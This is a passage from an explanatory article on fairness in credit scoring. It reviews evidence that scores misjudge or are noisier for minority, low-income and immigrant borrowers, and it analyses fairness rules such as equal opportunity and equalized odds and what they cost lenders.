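Dropping account age removes much of this penalty. Among people with clean records, it narrowed the gap in average score between recent immigrants and the native-born from 14.6 points to 7.6. But account age is a useful predictor for most people. Without it, 46% of people's scores moved at least a point in the wrong direction (down for people who went on to repay, up for those who defaulted), while 30% moved in the right direction.

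A lower cutoff for recent immigrants would correct for their low scores without changing the cutoff for anyone else, but it would not improve the ranking among them. Someone who arrived two years ago probably needs a larger correction than someone who arrived nine years ago. The Board suggested adding information instead, such as credit records from immigrants' home countries and payments for rent and utilities. This could improve the ranking as well as the overall level of immigrants' scores, and the lender would not have to treat immigrants as a separate group.

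### Newer evidence

The Board's files are more than 20 years old and cover only 18 months of a fairly good economy, before the financial crisis of 2008. Developers have since replaced the scoring models. Newer studies allow a partial check of the Board's findings.

VantageScore (2022) tested VantageScore 4.0 on credit cards and first mortgages and reported no measurable difference in default for Black or Hispanic consumers in any band of scores. But it inferred ethnicity from people's ZIP codes, which hides part of any difference. For example, 60% of people in the ZIP codes classed as Black might be Black, compared with 10% elsewhere. If Black borrowers defaulted 4 percentage points more often than others with the same score, the test would then show a gap of only 2 percentage points. In the 2007 data, the gap in average score between Black and white people fell from 28.4 points to 15.1 when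 Federal Reserve Board staff used the racial makeup of a person's census block in place of the person's own race. A ZIP code covers a much larger area than a block, so it is probably an even weaker guide to a person's race.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked individual credit files to census records. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time*, their data cover more than 25 million Americans, and they also studied VantageScore 4.0. An earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black people and people from low-income families fell behind on payments more often than others with the same score, but that another definition of bias gives the opposite result. When bias is defined by accuracy, though, its direction is the same as in 2007, and Coots and colleagues found the same for Black borrowers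 on an online lending platform, so the 2022 test probably missed a real difference.

Cookson and colleagues have the best recent data on immigrants. They used a 10% sample of TransUnion files from 2000 to 2024, classed people as immigrants if they had received a Social Security number at age 21 or later, and focused on 344,261 who did so in their twenties. At age 30, these immigrants had an average VantageScore of 661, compared with 626 for non-immigrants, and by age 40 the gap had grown from 35 points to 39. Among people with a credit card, immigrants were also less likely at every age to be 90 days behind on a debt.

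This does not contradict the lower scores that the Board reported for recent immigrants with clean records, because the comparison groups differ. The Board compared recent immigrants with native-born people of all ages, many of whom had decades of credit history, while Cookson and colleagues compared people born in the same years. A newcomer's score can be higher than a native-born 30-year-old's and still be too low.

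Cookson and colleagues found that immigrants' access to credit lagged behind their scores. About 69% of immigrants in the sample had ever had a car loan, compared with 82% of non-immigrants, and immigrants' limits on each credit card stayed lower for years. Some immigrants may want less credit because they prefer to pay cash or expect to leave the country, but immigrants in their twenties had applied for credit more recently, on average, than non-immigrants of that age. The researchers think lenders may count a short credit history against immigrants separately from the score. If so, correcting the score cutoff would remove only part of the obstacle to borrowing. The study did not compare default rates among people with equal scores, so it cannot show whether today's scores still underrate immigrants.

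### Why people with equal scores default at different rates

If people in two groups have the same scores but default at different rates, group membership helps predict default beyond what the score predicts. This does not mean that membership causes default. The Federal Reserve Board wrote that its data gave "essentially no insight" into cause and effect. The recorded defaults may also be biased.

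One likely cause is that credit files leave out wealth and job security. Two people can have identical files when only one has savings to live on after losing a job. In 2004 the median net worth of Black and Hispanic households was about 10% to 15% of the median for white households, and they were more likely to have been out of work recently. But Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps in delinquency between groups. They also estimated, from people whose families moved, that childhood surroundings explain around half of the differences between hometowns. These figures describe the whole gap in delinquency, including the part that scores already capture, so the shares could differ among people with equal scores.

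Costlier loans are another possible cause of the difference in default. At equal scores, Black borrowers in the 2007 study paid mortgage rates 0.39 percentage points higher than white borrowers. If higher costs were pushing people into default, adjusting for loan terms should have shrunk the difference, but Federal Reserve Board staff found that it stayed virtually the same. This result weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the staff could not estimate interest rates on credit cards, where the difference in default was among the largest. They also adjusted only for the terms of new loans, so older, more expensive debts could still have strained borrowers' budgets.

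Some of the gap could arise even if the score were equally noisy for everyone. Suppose each person's score is either 10 points above or 10 points below their true chance of repaying, with equal probability. Then people who score 80 have a true chance of repaying of either 70% or 90%. In a group with twice as many people at 70% as at 90%, those who score 80 repay at an average rate of 77%. In a group with the opposite mix, they repay at 83%. This would produce the pattern the Board found for most groups, in which groups with low average scores defaulted more than predicted and groups with high average scores defaulted less. Equal noise cannot explain the result for recent immigrants, whose average score was slightly below the overall average but who defaulted less than predicted.

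Lenders' choices also affect the comparison, because only people who got a loan can default on it. Black applicants and recent immigrants both seem to have been refused more often than others with the same score, judging by how often lenders checked their files and no new loan followed. If lenders were turning away the riskier applicants in these groups, the remaining borrowers would look safer than the group as a whole. The true error would then be larger than the measured one for Black borrowers and smaller for recent immigrants. This might help explain why recent immigrants did so much better than predicted on new loans. A lender that lowered its cutoff for immigrants based on those figures could find that the additional borrowers defaulted more often than it expected.

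## When the score is less informative about one group

A lender that misjudges a group's overall level of risk can fix the mistake by moving the group's cutoff. If the score instead sorts people in one group poorly, moving the cutoff changes how many of them are approved but doesn't help the lender tell the good risks from the bad ones.

The ROC curve shows why. A group's curve depends only on the order in which the score ranks its repayers and defaulters, so a lender that lowers the cutoff just moves along the curve, taking on repayers and defaulters in whatever mix it meets at each score. If people at a given score repay with probability *p* and the group's base rate is *q*, the slope of the curve at that score is

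*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If a loan breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment and 80% of the group repays, the lender should lower the cutoff until the slope of the curve (the share of repayers approved plotted against the share of defaulters approved) falls to about 1.14. Below that cutoff, each further 1% of the group's defaulters comes with less than 1.14% of its repayers, so the additional loans lose money. A noisier score has a lower curve, and no choice of cutoff can put the lender above it.

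Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit with credit bureau data in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*. They set a separate cutoff for low- and moderate-income neighborhoods so that creditworthy people there would get loans as often as creditworthy people elsewhere. According to an early draft of the paper, the change also led the model to class more defaulters as good risks.

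### A model of unequal noise

Suppose creditworthiness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The lender's profit rises steadily with creditworthiness, and a loan breaks even at 0.5, so lending to 31% of each group would be profitable. But the lender sees only a signal, equal to a person's creditworthiness plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B.

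A very high signal usually reflects both high creditworthiness and lucky noise, so the lender should adjust it toward the average. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the best estimate of creditworthiness from a signal *s* is *s* / (1 + *σ*²). The lender therefore multiplies signals by 0.80 in group A and by 0.45 in group B. An applicant with a signal of 1 has an expected creditworthiness of 0.80 in group A, which is high enough to get a loan, but only 0.45 in group B, which is too low.

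The best cutoff for each group is the signal at which the estimate equals 0.5, which is 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5 × 2.21 = 1.105 for group B. The last row of the table shows the results if the lender applies group A's cutoff to group B.

| Group | Signal cutoff | Share approved | Qualified people approved | Unqualified people approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 29% | 76% | 8% |
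| B | 1.105 | 23% | 51% | 10% |
| B, with A's cutoff | 0.625 | 34% | 66% | 19% |

The groups are equally creditworthy, but the lender approves fewer people in group B. It also makes more mistakes of both kinds in that group, refusing about half of the qualified people and approving a larger share of the unqualified ones than in group A. If the lender used group A's cutoff for group B, it would approve more of group B's qualified people, though still a smaller share than in group A, and almost twice as many unqualified people as it does now. Only better information reduces both kinds of mistake at once. If the noise in group B fell to 0.5, the first row would describe both groups.

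In this example, the separate cutoff that makes decisions most accurate lowers group B's approval rate from 34% to 23%, because a signal just above 0.625 is not good enough evidence when the signal is so noisy.

The effect on approvals reverses if the bar is below the average. If loans break even at −0.5, 69% of each group qualify, and the best cutoffs are −0.625 for group A and −1.105 for group B. The lender approves 71% of group A and 77% of group B, because it attributes more of a bad signal in group B to chance. All of the extra approvals go to people who don't qualify. The lender approves 49% of the unqualified people in group B, compared with 24% in group A, but slightly fewer of the qualified people (90% compared with 92%). A high approval rate for a group therefore doesn't show that the score serves its creditworthy members well.

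The right gap between the two cutoffs is 0.96 times the bar, so it is zero when the bar is at the average and has opposite signs above and below it. A lender correcting for noise therefore can't use the same adjustment for every bar, although it could when the score understated everyone in group B by 6 points.

### How unequal the noise is in American mortgage lending

Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0 on people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They linked TransUnion files on 50 million consumers to property records and marketing data, and inferred minority status from names and addresses. To include rejected applicants, they counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on a non-mortgage debt within two years as having defaulted.

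The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others, a difference of 7%. This means the score ranks a randomly chosen repayer and defaulter in the wrong order about 20% of the time for minority applicants and 14% of the time for others. For the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, the AUC was 0.787, 9% below the 0.868 for everyone else.

The researchers then estimated a model of mortgage lending much like the one above, with a second signal for everything else a lender knows, such as the size of the down payment. They estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Their figures imply a ratio of only about 1.2 for low-income applicants. The example above also uses a ratio of 2.2 but has far more noise overall. In the mortgage estimates, the variance of the noise is about 15% of the variance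 in true creditworthiness among minority applicants and 2% among others, compared with 121% and 25% in the example.

Blattner and Nelson used the model to simulate what would happen if the score were as precise for minority applicants as for others, and as precise for low-income applicants as for higher-income applicants. They also simulated lenders who had only the score. A refusal is wrongful if the applicant's true creditworthiness was above the lender's bar, and an approval is wrongful if it was below.

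| Information | Group | Approval rate | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is now | Minority | 37.4% | 9.7% | 14.1% |
| Equal precision | Minority | 45.4% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Score only | Minority | 37.4% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| As it is now | Low income | 35.7% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Equal precision | Low income | 36.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Score only | Low income | 33.7% | 12.6% | 7.6% |

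If the score were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate of minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, and the gap with other applicants would shrink from 17.1 points to 9.1. Fewer wrongful refusals account for nearly half of the increase in approvals. Some of the rest probably comes from the model's assumption that competition leaves lenders with no profit on average, so they can lower their cutoff when they make fewer bad loans.

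For low-income applicants, the approval gap would shrink by less than one point. Better information would mostly prevent loans to them that should have been refused, and wrongful refusals would rise. The abstract's claim that equal precision could close about half of the approval gap for "disadvantaged groups" therefore holds only for minority applicants.

The study also suggests that separate cutoffs by minority status would correct little in this market. Among applicants whom lenders only just approved, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted. The estimates are imprecise, but they are what one would expect if lenders already held both groups to about the same standard of risk. If so, lenders could approve more minority applicants by lowering the cutoff for that group, but this would not make their decisions more accurate.

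*How Costly is Noise?* is still a working paper. The 2022 version listed on Nelson's Chicago Booth page has a new abstract, which leaves out the mortgage simulation and focuses on where the errors come from. It attributes them to noise, not bias against any particular group, and reports that machine learning, separate models and non-traditional bureau data all fail to remove the difference in noise between groups.

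### Where the noise comes from

Blattner and Nelson divide a score's error into three parts. Let *f* be the prediction of a model fitted to everyone, *f_g* the prediction of a model fitted only to group *g* from the same credit files, *h_g* the prediction such a model would make from ideal data, and *θ* the truth. Then

*f* − *θ* = (*f* − *f_g*) + (*f_g* − *h_g*) + (*h_g* − *θ*)

The first part is approximation error, which arises when one model has to fit groups whose credit files predict default in different ways. The second is data error, which comes from files that hold too little information or the wrong kind. The third is irreducible error, which would remain even with ideal data because some people's finances are harder to predict.

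The researchers tested for approximation error by building their own models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants. The best model used 219 facts from each file and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.047 lower for minority applicants than for others. The difference was 0.048 when the researchers trained a separate model for each group, and 0.046 when they gave both groups equal weight in the training data.

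Separate models barely helped because the same facts predicted default in much the same way in both groups. A record with one old credit card contains little information for predicting default, whichever group's data the developer uses to interpret it. A simpler model that was worse at guessing group membership had about the same accuracy gap and gained no more from separate training, which suggests that the benefit wasn't small merely because the pooled model could already infer each person's group.

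Better models improved accuracy for every group. Replacing VantageScore with XGBoost increased the AUC from 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants and from 0.829 to 0.887 for others, so XGBoost was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for everyone else. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute their own model's gains for minority borrowers to its better performance with low-quality data. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* found that its models identified creditworthy people better in every group but remained more accurate for the majority. A lender can therefore help group B a good deal by adopting a better model, even if most of the gap between the groups remains.

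Data error accounts for about half of the accuracy gap. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also 0.72 for people who had once fallen 90 days behind, and 0.82 for people with clean records. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

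Many low scorers may already have plenty of information on file, but of a kind that doesn't distinguish people who have recovered from those who will default again. People often describe the problem as one of thin files, meaning files with few accounts or a short history. Bakker and colleagues found, however, that by age 30 Black Americans had an average of 10 accounts on their credit reports and white Americans 11. Their repayment records differed much more, with 73% of Black people and 36% of white people having been 90 days behind on something in the previous four years. Similarly, in the mortgage data, thin but clean files were about equally common among minority applicants (14%) and others (15%), while 24% of minority applicants and 11% of others had a thin file with a serious default on it.

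The other half of the gap comes mostly from people with clean records, whose first default is harder to predict if they belong to a minority group. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files usually omit, did not help. Blattner and Nelson think the cause may be irreducible error, because the incomes of minority and low-income workers rise and fall more with the economy. They didn't measure this directly, and they acknowledge that data they lacked, such as bank-account records, might explain some of it.

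Separate cutoffs can correct only approximation error, and only if the pooled model ranks a group's members correctly but gets their level of risk wrong. If it also ranks them incorrectly, the group needs its own model. Blattner and Nelson attribute almost all of the accuracy gap to data error and irreducible error, which cutoffs don't affect. Errors in level don't change the AUC, so their comparison of AUCs could not have detected them. But they also compared mean squared errors, which do reflect the level, and separate XGBoost models didn't reduce those either.

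### A gap that looks like noise

Differences in error rates between groups can have causes other than noise. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, trained a model on 1.3 million loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, made between 2007 and 2018. The model's recall, the share of defaulters it flagged, was 72.8% for those who earned less than $50,000 a year and 56.0% for those who earned more than $100,000. A lender using the model would have approved the other 27% and 44%.

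This need not contradict the mortgage study, although the model seems to be worse at judging high earners. Recall describes one point on a group's curve, not the height of the curve. High earners default less, so the model gives most of them low predicted risks, and more of their defaulters fall on the safe side of a single cutoff. The model was about equally well calibrated in each income group, which fits this explanation. A stricter cutoff for high earners would close the gap in recall but would also refuse more high earners who would have repaid. It would not change any gap in AUC, which Boddupalli did not report by income.

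Boddupalli tried to close the gap by removing information from the model. Removing income reduced the gap in recall from 16.9 percentage points to 7.5, and also removing the loan's interest rate reduced it to 3.6. Removing the interest rate made the groups more equal partly by making the model worse for both, with recall falling from 68.8% to 62.8% for low earners and from 61.4% to 59.2% for high earners.

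### Adding information

If a score draws on too little information about a group, the direct remedy is to collect more. Rent is the obvious candidate because it is the largest regular payment many people without a mortgage make, and most rent payments are never reported to a credit bureau. In 2025, 13% of consumers had their rent reported, up from 11% a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *TransUnion Says More Rent Payments Being Reported to Credit Reporting Agencies* (2025).

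The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, tested rent reporting in a randomized trial with tenants of affordable housing. GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025) describes the design. Tenants chose whether to join, and only on-time payments went to the bureau. The organizers began reporting immediately for half of the volunteers and four months later for the rest, who served as a comparison group. NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing, says that reporting helped tenants with low or no credit scores reach scores above 601.

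That benefits those tenants, but it doesn't show that the score got better at telling repayers from defaulters. Adding 50 points to every renter's score would also lift many of them above 601 without changing their order. To find out whether the curve has risen, researchers would have to follow the tenants' later loans and check whether those with good rent records defaulted less than others with otherwise similar credit records.

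VantageScore reported that its own model, VantageScore 4.0, identified 11% more defaults when it included on-time rent payments supplied by Esusu, a rent-reporting company that also took part in the trial. In the same study, people who previously had no credit record got an average score of 654 once the score included their rent, and 99.7% of them scored at least 620, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Millions More Would Be Mortgage-Ready If Their Rental Payments Were Reported*. A lender with a cutoff of 620 would therefore approve almost all of them. The rent data would have moved them across the cutoff as a group, but the lender would still have almost no way to tell them apart at that cutoff.

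Reporting only good payments also limits how much a lender can learn. If a tenant's file shows no rent, the tenant may have missed payments, or the landlord may not take part. Reporting missed payments too would be more informative, but it would hurt some of the people the policy is meant to help. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) estimates that rent reporting could affect the scores of about 60% of American renters. About 43% could see fairly large improvements, and the other 17% could see small improvements or declines. Renters who already have trouble getting the credit they want are more likely than others to be in that 17%. Toh says the eventual effect on access to credit is unknown.

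Bank-account records show what a person earns, spends and saves, so they might help with the clean files that Blattner and Nelson found hard to judge. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, measured the value of account data by combining it with credit bureau data. According to a later summary, the researchers compared their models' predictions with what happened on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The account data improved accuracy and access to credit, though less than machine learning did, and the two together worked best. But the researchers had too little data to judge the effect on people with little or no credit history, who probably stand to gain the most.

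More information doesn't always raise a group's scores. Bakker and colleagues cite mortgage research in which adding more account information would widen the gap between Black and white applicants' scores. In the normal model, reducing the noise in group B's scores raises its approval rate when the cutoff is above the group's average and lowers it when the cutoff is below. Either way, the lender approves more of the qualified people and fewer of the unqualified ones.

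Lenders can also get the missing information by making loans. Blattner told Stanford GSB that a bank could lend to some people with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. This would help break a cycle that she and Nelson describe, in which people who can't get loans never build the credit records they need to get them. The Minneapolis Fed reports a pattern that fits this account. Among people who never miss a payment, Black 25-year-olds score on average more than 30 points lower than white 25-year-olds, and the gap shrinks by more than half by middle age. In the meantime, reliable borrowers can face years of refusals or higher interest rates.

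## Cutoffs that give people who would repay the same chance of a loan

Even the most accurate cutoffs can give people who would repay a much smaller chance of a loan in one group than in another. A lender that wants to spread its mistakes more evenly across groups usually has to give up some accuracy, and how much depends on what it tries to equalize.

The simplest rule is equal approval rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of every group. For two groups, A and B, it compares with equal opportunity and equalized odds as follows:

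- Equal approval rates: Pr(approved | A) = Pr(approved | B)
- Equal opportunity: Pr(approved | would repay, A) = Pr(approved | would repay, B)
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, and also Pr(approved | would default, A) = Pr(approved | would default, B)

Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds, object to equal approval rates for two reasons. A lender could meet that requirement by choosing carefully in group A and picking people at random in group B, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if 80% of one group would repay but only 60% of the other, the requirement would prevent a lender that could predict repayment perfectly from approving exactly the people who would repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both allow this.

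### Choosing points on the ROC curves

To find the cutoffs, Hardt and colleagues draw a separate ROC curve for each group, with the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for each group, so the lender draws a horizontal line across the graph and uses the cutoffs where the line meets the curves.

Suppose the score is noisier for group B, so that group's curve is lower. The table lists a few of the available cutoffs.

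| Cutoff | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high | 50% | 10% |
| Group A, middle | 75% | 20% |
| Group A, low | 90% | 50% |
| Group B, high | 60% | 20% |
| Group B, low | 75% | 40% |

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by using the middle cutoff for group A and the low cutoff for group B. In each group, three-quarters of the people who would repay then get a loan, but the share of people who would default and still get a loan is twice as high in group B as in group A.

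Many other heights would satisfy equal opportunity too, and a lender would choose the most profitable one. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, derive the condition it has to meet. Let *N_g* be the number of people in group *g* who would repay, *p_g* the repayment chance of the last person approved in that group, and *b* the break-even chance. Raising the line slightly adds repayers to each group in proportion to *N_g*, and each added repayer comes with (1 − *p_g*)/*p_g* defaulters. The profit per added repayer is therefore proportional to 1 − *b*/*p_g*, and at the best height the gains in one group cancel the losses in the other:

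*N_A* × (1 − *b*/*p_A*) + *N_B* × (1 − *b*/*p_B*) = 0

If a lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying, and both groups have the same number of repayers, lowering the cutoff to 75% in group B means the lender should raise it to about 90% in group A. Equal opportunity can therefore make loans harder to get in the better-served group as well as easier to get in the other. If group A instead has four times as many repayers as group B, its cutoff should be 84%. The smaller a group is, the more its own cutoff moves.

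### Why equalized odds usually needs a lottery

Equalized odds requires the same point for both groups, not just the same height. Two curves may cross, but the lender could make many mistakes at that point. With three or more groups, the curves are unlikely to share any point except the corners, where the lender approves everyone or nobody.

In the example, group B's high cutoff approves 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. No single cutoff gives group A those rates, because its curve is higher. Its middle cutoff approves the same 20% of defaulters but 75% of repayers. To match group B's rates, the lender has to deliberately select borrowers less accurately in group A. Hardt and colleagues do this with two cutoffs and a lottery. The lender approves everyone in group A above the high cutoff, refuses everyone below the low cutoff, and approves a random quarter of the people in between. The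 people above the high cutoff include 50% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, and the people in between include another 40% of each. The lender therefore approves 50% + ¼ × 40% = 60% of repayers and 10% + ¼ × 40% = 20% of defaulters, as in group B.

The method works because a lottery between two cutoffs produces a point on the straight line between their points on the curve, and that line lies below the curve because the curve bulges upward. By changing the cutoffs and the odds, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. But compared with the middle cutoff, the lottery denies loans to one in five of the creditworthy people in group A who would have received one, without preventing any defaults.

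The lottery can also treat individuals oddly. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, worked out such a rule for Black and white borrowers using the 2003 TransUnion scores on a scale up to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both get a 50% chance of a loan, although the lower scorer is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being hardly riskier than one with 25. Black applicants between their own two cutoffs get a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant is offered.

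Small and colleagues replace the fixed odds with a chance of approval that rises smoothly with the score, while keeping error rates equal across groups. This is possible because many lotteries give the same pair of error rates. The change removes the sudden jumps in the odds of approval, but two people with identical files can still get different decisions.

### How good the adjusted rule is

Hardt and colleagues prove that, when the score is ideal, a lender gains nothing by building fairness into the scoring model instead of adjusting the cutoffs afterward. An ideal score here is one that equals the chance of repayment given everything in the application, including the applicant's group.

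The proof compares the adjusted score with any fair rule that uses the whole application. Suppose that for each applicant, the lender picks a random person from the same group with the same ideal score and applies the rule to that person's file instead. The ideal score captures everything the file reveals about repayment, so on average the swap doesn't change the share of repayers or the share of defaulters approved in each group. The lender can therefore match the rule's approval rates using only the score, the group and some randomness.

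Real scores are not ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on what an imperfect score costs the lender. For every cutoff, they compare the share of people above it on the real score with the share above it on the ideal score, separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. Let *d* be the largest difference. Compared with the best fair rule of any kind, the best fair rule based on the real score adds a cost per applicant of at most 2√2 × *d* times the cost of the more expensive mistake. If *d* is 0.01 and the more expensive mistake is a default that costs $82, the limit is about $2.30 per applicant.

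For ordinary credit scores the guarantee is probably weaker. Albanesi and Vamossy raised the AUC by about 0.06 with the same kind of credit data, which implies that *d* is at least 0.03. The limit is then about $7 per applicant, which is a lot when a good loan earns $18. Even a rule close to the best fair rule can be poor if the application doesn't contain enough information to tell who will repay.

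### What each rule costs in the TransUnion data

Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on the 2003 TransUnion scores, with borrowers grouped as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They found the most profitable cutoffs under each rule for a lender that breaks even when a borrower has an 82% chance of repaying.

| Rule | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, each at an 82% chance | 100% |
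| Single cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of profit. That is about ten times the 0.7% that separate cutoffs gain by making decisions more accurate, but less than a quarter of what equal approval rates cost.

The two aims also require opposite changes to the cutoff for Black applicants. Under a single cutoff, Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would repay, so equal opportunity requires a lower cutoff for Black applicants. But a lender correcting only for accuracy would raise their cutoff, because the score overstates how likely they are to repay. Within each race, the equal-opportunity cutoff lies between the most profitable cutoff and the one that equalizes approval rates. Equalizing approval rates overcorrects, making Black people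 who would repay more likely to get a loan than people in the other groups who would repay.

Equalized odds costs the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the lender has to treat every group's score as if it were only as informative as the least informative one. The score predicts best for white borrowers, and under equal opportunity the lender can still use that accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds prevents this, so the lender lends more cautiously, and creditworthy people in all four groups find it slightly harder to get a loan.

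These percentages would differ for a real lender, because the cost of each rule depends on the break-even chance, and the 82% used here is only illustrative.

### Lower cutoffs for lower-income neighborhoods

The Philadelphia Fed's researchers applied equal opportunity to neighborhoods instead of races. In the 2022 draft of *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, they compared low- and moderate-income areas, where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's, with all other areas. They built one score with logistic regression, the traditional method, and another with XGBoost. Both used a sample of Equifax credit files from 2000 to 2021 that left out people who were already 90 days behind on a debt.

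In data from 2014 and 2015, with XGBoost and a single cutoff, 91% of creditworthy people in higher-income areas qualified for a loan, compared with 85% in lower-income areas. The researchers then lowered the cutoff in lower-income areas until the rates were about equal. Unlike Hardt and colleagues, they left the cutoff in higher-income areas unchanged so that nobody there would lose a loan. They also tried going only a third or two-thirds of the way, for a regulator who would accept some remaining gap in exchange for a smaller cost.

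Closing the gap completely reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%, assuming one default cancels the gains on four good loans. That is much less than the 7.2% in the TransUnion case study, but this gap was smaller to begin with, and this lender changed the cutoff for only a minority of its applicants.

In lower-income areas, the lower cutoff raised the share of people who would get a loan and repay it from 58.6% to 68.2%. It also raised the share who would get a loan and default from 2.3% to 4.1%. For each additional person who would default, about five more would get a loan and repay it. The default rate among approved borrowers in those areas rose from 3.8% to 5.7%.

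These shares don't fit the reported loss of profit. About 84% of the additional borrowers would repay, and loans in the simulation break even at 80%, so lending to them should have raised profit slightly. The cost to lenders seems small, but the 0.6% is not a precise estimate. The simulation also assumes that people would repay a new loan as reliably as they repaid the debts already in their files.

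A default also harms the borrower. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a plain-language guide to the research, lists aggressive debt collection, court action and a much lower credit score, which makes it harder to borrow again. The researchers therefore count people who get a loan and default as worse off under the policy, and people who would have defaulted but were refused a loan as unaffected. By this measure, lowering the cutoff helps some people and harms others in the neighborhoods it is supposed to help.

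### How extra defaults can lower a group's scores

Liu and colleagues ask what happens to a group's average credit score after a lender changes its cutoff. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's score and defaulting takes away 150. If someone repays with probability *p*, a loan changes their score on average by

75 × *p* − 150 × (1 − *p*) = 225 × *p* − 150

which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a good loan breaks even at 80%. Loans to people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80% therefore lose money for the lender but raise the borrowers' scores on average. Below 67%, both the lender and the average borrower lose.

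As the lender lowers a group's cutoff, the group's average score rises at first. It peaks when the last person approved has a 67% chance of repaying. Each loan beyond that point lowers the average, which eventually falls below what it would have been if nobody in the group had borrowed. For example, 100 loans to people with a 90% chance of repaying add 5,250 points in total, and 140 loans to people with a 50% chance subtract the same amount.

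A lender that only wants profit stops at 80%, so it never lowers a group's average score in this model. Requiring equal approval rates or equal opportunity can lower that average, and the risk is greatest for a small group. The lender loses less money by lending too freely to a small group than by turning away profitable borrowers in the large one, so it meets the requirement mostly by lowering the small group's cutoff.

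Liu and colleagues ran the model on the TransUnion data with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost four times as much as a good loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered the group's average score, because lenders were so cautious that even the extra borrowers were fairly likely to repay.

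Liu and colleagues show that in some populations, equal opportunity lowers a group's average score while equal approval rates raise it. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if, without the rule, a lender would approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group but a larger share of its creditworthy members, which is possible when the disadvantaged group contains both very safe and very risky people.

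The result also depends on whether the score is accurate. If it understates a group's chance of repaying, a profit-seeking lender approves too few people in that group and can lower the cutoff further before average scores fall. Correcting the score and meeting the fairness requirement would then both increase lending to the group.

Liu and colleagues used a simple model. They assumed the 75-point gain and 150-point loss, followed scores for only one round of lending, and assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. An average can also hide a lot of harm. Borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying gain 7.5 points on average, but three in ten of them lose 150 points. The model leaves out any benefit people get from the car or house they borrowed to buy.

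Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct rule. The lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up and lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff as far as that allows, but stops before further loans would reduce the group's average score. This avoids lending too much just to match another group's rate, but the lender has to know how loans affect borrowers' scores.

Equal opportunity ignores how many defaulters the lender approves, so harm to defaulters is also a reason to consider equalized odds. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, recommend equalized odds for credit because wrongly rejecting applicants denies them an opportunity and wrongly approving them leaves them in debt. They compared methods on seven sets of credit data and concluded that lenders could reduce unfairness to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. Methods that change how the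 model learns gave a good balance of profit and fairness. Adjusting the scores afterward works with any model, but they warn that it is often less effective and can reduce accuracy substantially.

Their measure of unfairness, though, adds the difference in false positive rates to the difference in true positive rates before taking the absolute value, so the two can cancel. If a lender approves 10 percentage points fewer of one group's repayers than of the other's, but 10 points more of its defaulters, the measure is zero. A score that is noisier for one group produces this pattern, so the measure could miss much of the problem that equalized odds is meant to address.

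### Approved borrowers who repay at different rates

Cutoffs that even out the chances of creditworthy applicants do not even out repayment among the people who get loans. Let *q* be a group's base rate. The odds that an approved borrower repays are

(true positive rate / false positive rate) × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Under equalized odds, the lender approves the same share of repayers in every group and the same share of defaulters. If the groups have different repayment rates overall, their approved borrowers will too. Suppose the lender approves 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, about 92% of approved borrowers in group A repay, compared with just under 82% in group B.

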